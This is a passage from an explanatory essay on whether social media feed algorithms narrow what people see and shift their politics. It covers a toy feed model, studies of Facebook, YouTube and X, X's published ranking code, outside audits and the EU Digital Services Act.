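| Shares follow clicks, but the user tires of a topic she sees often | 54.5% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| Shares follow clicks per post shown | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

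Reserving part of the feed like this is a simple form of exploration: showing some posts regardless of what the user has clicked on before. It keeps politics from disappearing and continues to give the software evidence about her interest in it. In the third version, a topic's click rate falls by four percentage points for every ten points its share rises, and rises by four for every ten points its share falls. The feed settles where both topics have a click rate of 55%. If seeing more football instead made the user like it more, the feed would narrow faster than in the basic version.

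Tastes can also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. If the user's click rates swapped after ten rounds, so that she now preferred politics, the basic version would need another ten rounds just to return to equal shares. If the change came later, the feed might not recover at all. After 20 rounds, politics has a share of about 2.5%, or half a post in a feed of 20. If the software rounds that down to zero, she sees no political posts to click on, so the software cannot detect the change in her tastes.

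If a system simply maximises clicks, its objective is enough to cause the narrowing, even without the loop. Once it has estimated the two click rates, it gets the most clicks by showing only football.

*Algorithms are not neutral* (2021) argues that clean data and good intentions do not prevent such effects. Its example is collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar tastes have liked. This method tends to favour popular items and make recommendations more alike. Favouring popular items can narrow what each person sees while making different people's feeds more similar, so a narrow feed is not necessarily a separate bubble.

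### Whether feeds narrow what people see

Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, all then at Facebook, published an early large study, *Exposure to Ideologically Diverse News and Opinion on Facebook* (2015). They analysed the news seen by 10.1 million American users who had stated their political leaning, comparing what users' friends had shared, what the feed displayed and what the users clicked on.

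The feed's ranking reduced the share of news from the other political side by about 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals. Users' own choices of what to click reduced it by a further 17% for conservatives and 6% for liberals. Bakshy and his co-authors concluded that individual choice limited exposure more than the algorithm did, although in their figures this was not true of liberals. The study also covered only users who state a political leaning in their profiles, which most people on Facebook do not do.

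In an interview with Fast Forward Labs (2016), Pariser agreed with Zeynep Tufekci that personal choice adds to filtering rather than excusing it. A chart in the Facebook study's appendix supports them, showing that people were more likely to click on an item the higher it appeared in the feed. So the clicks that Bakshy and his co-authors attributed to choice partly reflected the ranking.

Brendan Nyhan and colleagues later confirmed with Meta's data that exposure on Facebook is lopsided. They reported in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023) that the median American adult user got 50.4% of the content in her feed from sources that shared her politics. This doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed, since people choose their friends and the pages they follow.

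Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) trained automated accounts on the viewing histories of real YouTube users to separate the effect of the site's recommendations from that of users' own choices. Some accounts then kept copying the user, while others picked videos from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. According to *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds* (The Brighter Side of News), the accounts that followed the recommendations consumed less partisan content on average than the corresponding users. When an account stopped watching partisan videos, the recommendations beside each video became moderate after about 30 videos, but those on the home page changed more slowly.

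Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reached a much more alarming conclusion about YouTube. Over hundreds of clicks and views, its researchers found that the site kept recommending videos with the same political slant to anyone who had watched some Fox News or MSNBC, and that the effect was stronger for Fox News. Both findings may be right, because they concern different questions. YouTube can offer a Fox News viewer one conservative video after another and still offer fewer than she would have chosen herself. Those videos show that her recommendations are narrow, but only a comparison with her own choices can show whether the software made her viewing narrower.

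A feed can also favour one political side without showing each user more posts from her own side. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues captured the first 100 posts that users of X, formerly Twitter, would have seen in two versions of their feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The algorithmic feed selects and orders posts by predicted interest, and includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. Among Republicans and independents, the shares were 54.2% and 52.4%.

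By this measure, the algorithm showed Democrats slightly more content from the other side, the opposite of what Pariser's theory predicts. The theory fitted posts by political activists better, because the algorithm mainly promoted activists from the user's own side. The algorithm also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations.

### Whether feeds change opinions

A narrower feed doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. Academics working with Meta tested this in several experiments during the 2020 American election. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly assigned about 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to either a chronological feed or their usual one for three months. The chronological group spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, but also more from untrustworthy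 sources. The change had no significant effect on polarisation or other key political attitudes.

Nyhan and colleagues kept the algorithm but reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of their 23,377 participants, also for three months. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes specified in advance, including hostility to the other party and extreme views on issues. Their study tests the filter bubble more directly because it changed the political mix of the feed and left most other features alone.

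In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to create filter bubbles. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people used a YouTube-like website with real videos and either politically balanced or slanted recommendations. The slant substantially changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions about policy. However, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to Penn CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

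The main exception is the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, which randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X let people choose between the two, and 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the change in the share of users, in percentage points, compared with people who kept the same feed.

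| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events to guard against chance findings, switching it on still moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

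Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists they discovered there. By the end, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed with the chronological feed. A person who switches the algorithm off still follows the accounts she found through it, so her feed still reflects its earlier recommendations.

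This could also explain why the chronological feed had no effect in the Meta experiment, where participants had already used the algorithm. But the explanation is uncertain because the results for switching the algorithm on come from only about 1,200 people, who had chosen to leave X's default setting. They were older and better educated on average than the other participants. The researchers checked that these differences did not account for the result, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways that nobody measured, such as their desire for control.

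In another experiment on X, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move only posts expressing hostility towards the other party, or support for undemocratic practices, up or down the feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days, this had shifted their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The hostility of the posts may therefore matter more for polarisation than how many come from the user's own side.

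### Exaggerated, or too slow to measure

Sceptics can point to a consistent lack of strong evidence for filter bubbles. The 2016 paper *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* quotes an expert group that warned the European Commission in 2013 that filtering would create "more insulated communities". The paper itself found little empirical evidence for such fears. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of Google's search engine, Pariser's original example, have also found little evidence of bubbles. Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now lies with people who claim that recommendations polarise users.

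Others reply that the experiments are too short. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions about current events may shift within weeks, while political identity takes much longer to change. In the football example, all four versions give football about 54% of the feed after one round, so an experiment that stopped there would not show whether a loop will almost eliminate politics or leave it with nearly half the feed.

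Experiments on individuals also miss effects that reach all users at once. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and these will appear in chronological feeds too. Comparing algorithmic and chronological feeds would then understate the algorithm's influence. Small effects can also matter on a very large platform. Paul, in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, quotes researchers who found little amplification of extremist videos but warned that even low levels could do damage across YouTube's user base over time.

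These are good reasons not to treat the null results as proof of safety, but they are not evidence of harm. The claim that isolating people by their inferred preferences changes their politics still lacks direct support, because the experiments that came closest to testing it found no clear effect. The X experiment is better evidence for a different claim, that a feed's algorithm can shift opinions in one direction. An examiner looking only for bubbles might have missed this shift, particularly among Democrats, whose feeds became more mixed.

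### What users click on and what they say they want

Pariser's distinction between the current and the aspirational self leads to a prediction that researchers can test more quickly. If software that maximises engagement (actions such as clicking, replying and sharing) serves only the current self, users who stop to think about its choices should not particularly like them. Most platforms use engagement as a proxy for what users value.

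*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, then showed people the tweets in random order and asked about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

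The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each. They left readers with a worse opinion of those opponents. Readers liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor guide to what users wanted to read about politics.

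Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets she had said she most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from her political opponents and less hostility towards her own side. Hostility towards her opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what users say they want might therefore make feeds more pleasant but also more one-sided, which is closer to Sunstein's fear than to Pariser's.

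The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to include. When they broke ties between equally popular tweets in favour of those without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no more one-sided. The study covered a single moment, so it can't show whether the effects on readers' opinions lasted.

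### What X's published code revealed

X is the only major social network that has published large parts of its ranking code, which makes it the best test of what such a disclosure can reveal. The first release came on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. He considered the most important item to be the formula that combined different kinds of engagement:

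score = Σ wₖ · Pₖ.

Pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action k, such as reposting or replying, and wₖ is the weight of that action. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), a reply had 27 times the weight of a repost. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of reposting a recipe and a 1% chance of replying to it. Counting only these two actions and giving a repost a weight of 1, the recipe scores 0.20 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.47. A provocative post with a 5% chance of a repost and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.86, so it ranks higher, although the user is less likely to repost or reply to it.

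An examiner could have suspected from these weights that the feed would favour arguments, but the weights don't show how often this happens, because that depends on which posts people reply to. The code also didn't include the formula, which Twitter changed often, stored separately and had to publish separately. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the 2015 Facebook study, called the release "highly redacted" in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*.

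X published code for a new system in January 2026 and extended it twice that year.

| Release | Main contents | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code for training the ranking models, and the weights for each kind of engagement | The trained models, users' data and most of the code for detecting rule violations |
| January 2026 | Code for a new ranking model and a list of 15 actions it predicts | The weights, the trained model and the training data |
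| May 2026 | A small trained model that outsiders can run | The full model used in the live feed |
| August 2026 | The weights, much of the filtering code and a tool that shows some users how ranking has affected their posts | The trained numbers of the live model, the advertising auction and some safety thresholds |

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) explains that X said in January it had removed every hand-written rule about which features of a post matter. A neural network derived from xAI's Grok model now predicts how each user will react. The code was therefore less informative than in 2023, because more of the decision depended on numbers the network had learned, which X did not publish. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release gave a "pretense" of transparency and that nobody could use it for an audit.

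Later releases answered part of this criticism. The May update, described in xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026), let outsiders run the whole process with a small model. In August, X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said in remarks reproduced on Slashdot that people could run the ranker outside the company. An anonymous guide to the code, *What's missing* (2026), reports that X published the scoring weights but withheld the live model's trained parameters. Researchers can therefore run a ranker built like X's, but not the one that orders people's feeds.

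The code is still useful to someone who knows what to look for. Narayanan noticed that the 2023 formula did not seem to reward pausing over a post. He welcomed this because people often pause over things they would never recommend. The 2026 list of predicted actions includes the time a user spends on a post. Comparing the releases therefore suggests that the objective changed in a way users could not have seen in their feeds.

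The code also contains a rule that lowers an author's score when she appears repeatedly in the same feed, but different authors can still express the same opinion. The network scores each post independently of the other candidate posts, so its predictions cannot balance the feed as a whole. An examiner could reasonably suspect that little in the system protects a variety of views, but would need real feeds to find out whether variety has declined.

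### Why code is not enough

The football example shows why. Its code is one line, which sets each topic's share in proportion to its clicks. If the user clicks on both topics equally often, the shares never change. If she clicks on football at a rate of 0.6 and politics at a rate of 0.5, politics almost disappears. A reader of the code cannot tell these cases apart, because the difference lies in the user's behaviour.

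Real systems are harder to predict because the software learns from users' behaviour as well as responding to it. Narayanan says that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. He also warns against inferring effects directly from code. In 2023, Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four, but this did not mean that two to four times as many people saw them. The effect depended on how users responded, and only Twitter could have measured it.

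Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment a few months after Twitter published its code, but they discovered the feed's conservative tilt by comparing feeds and interviewing users. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI doubts that publishing part of the newer system's code will settle complaints of political bias while the role of the Grok model remains unclear.

Twitter's own staff had found an earlier political tilt in the same way. When the company introduced its algorithm in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of them at Twitter, later used this group to show that the algorithm amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries they studied. Although they had full access to the code, they needed the comparison group to find the effect, and they still did not establish its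 cause. Outcome data also revealed the problem with the health-care algorithm that predicted cost.

### Audits from outside

Outsiders can collect some of this evidence without the company's permission. Automated accounts, like those that Hosseinmardi and colleagues used on YouTube, let researchers control exactly what data the software receives. Two accounts can watch the same videos until a chosen moment and then behave differently, so any later difference in recommendations must come from the new behaviour or from chance. But accounts that click by a fixed rule may not behave as people do, and they cannot show whether recommendations change people's opinions.

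Researchers can collect real feeds from volunteers who install a browser extension, and survey them about what they see. Milli and colleagues did both. However, volunteers are not typical users, and those in that study were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. In the X experiment, only 599 of the 4,965 participants ran the extension at the end, so its evidence on how feeds changed is much weaker than its evidence on opinions.

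Working with a platform company allows larger experiments but gives the company some influence over them. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the 2020 election experiments. The comparison was therefore between a chronological feed and an algorithm that temporarily differed from the usual one. Gauthier and colleagues avoided depending on X, but they note that a platform can change its algorithm during an independent study without telling anyone.

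Independent research also needs some access to data. Milli and colleagues obtained the chronological tweets through a data service that Twitter then provided to researchers. By the time Narayanan wrote about the published code, a few weeks after their study, Twitter had essentially ended such research through the service and dismissed its own algorithmic transparency team. These changes made the effects of the code harder to study, even though Twitter had published more of it.

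### Risk assessments and data access in European law

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their recommendations to users and offer them a feed without profiling. It also has rules meant for examiners. Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the serious risks their services create, at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to public debate, elections and the variety of the media, and the assessment must consider how the recommender system contributes to them. Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable measures against the risks they find.

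This approach examines effects instead of code, which suits a problem like the filter bubble, and it would also cover a political tilt. Its weakness is that the company assesses itself and can choose measures that make the problem look small. For instance, a platform might report that its users see posts from many accounts, without checking whether those accounts agree with one another. Independent auditors must review compliance every year, but the company selects and pays them.

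Article 40 lets approved researchers request data that a platform does not publish if they need it to study these risks. Detailed rules for such requests took effect in October 2025. To study narrowing, a researcher could request a year or more of data on the posts available to a sample of users, the posts the software chose, and the users' reactions. The data could show whether feeds narrow over time, which experiments lasting a few weeks cannot. If the company had kept a random comparison group, as Twitter did, its data could also show whether the algorithm caused the narrowing.

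The article gives researchers access to data but no right to run experiments, so those who want to study changes in opinion still need volunteers or a company willing to cooperate. Access has also been slow. In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get even public data.

### Gaming, secrecy and power

Companies often object that people will use what they learn about a system to manipulate it. In 2023 Twitter withheld most of its code for detecting rule violations for this reason, and in January 2026 X withheld its weights "for security reasons". The concern is reasonable, because if spammers knew that a reply was worth 27 reposts, they could organise groups to reply to one another.

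But secrecy does not prevent manipulation. Google kept its formula secret, yet Bozdag describes an industry that raised websites in its results by methods Google regarded as cheating. Narayanan argues that companies can detect manipulation and make their systems more resistant to it, but concedes that this is harder for a company that has dismissed many of its engineers. X's release of its weights in August also suggests that withholding them was not essential. The objection is weakest against disclosing effects, because a spammer gains nothing from learning that a feed contains 58% fewer posts from news organisations.

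A second objection is that ranking systems are trade secrets. But recommender systems built to maximise engagement follow a well-known pattern, and Narayanan thinks publishing their code reveals little except to people interested in technical details. The trained model and the data are more valuable, and publishing them could expose users' private behaviour. Article 40 addresses both concerns by giving access to approved researchers who can protect the data, rather than to the public. A platform may ask the authorities to change a request that would endanger its trade secrets or security, but it must propose another way to provide the data or a substitute that serves the same purpose.

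Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) make a more basic objection in *Seeing without Knowing*. They argue that when transparency is disconnected from power, people can see a harmful practice and nothing changes. Disclosure may then breed cynicism, or shift responsibility to individuals, who are expected to inform themselves and act. They also warn that a company can bury important facts in a mass of material, and that a system may change after someone has examined it.

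X's releases illustrate several of these problems. The August version was 10 to 15 times larger than the one before, and few people can read that much code. Readers also had to trust that X was running the published code. Elon Musk promised in July 2026 that outside reviewers would be able to verify that the live system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). This check would make the disclosure more credible, but it would not by itself show how the system affects users or require X to change it.

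Individual users have little power over such effects even when they know about them. Someone who learned about the tilt on X in 2023 could have switched to the chronological feed, but in the experiment that switch did not reverse the political effects. To reverse them, she would have had to notice which accounts she had found through the algorithm and unfollow them. She also cannot stop other people from writing posts to suit the algorithm.

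The best reply to Ananny and Crawford is that the information should go to someone who can act on it. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order a platform to correct a breach and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can't use this power against an effect that nobody has measured, and measuring one requires access to data as well as code. A regulator with the data must still decide how much narrowing or tilt is acceptable, a political judgement that disclosure can't settle.
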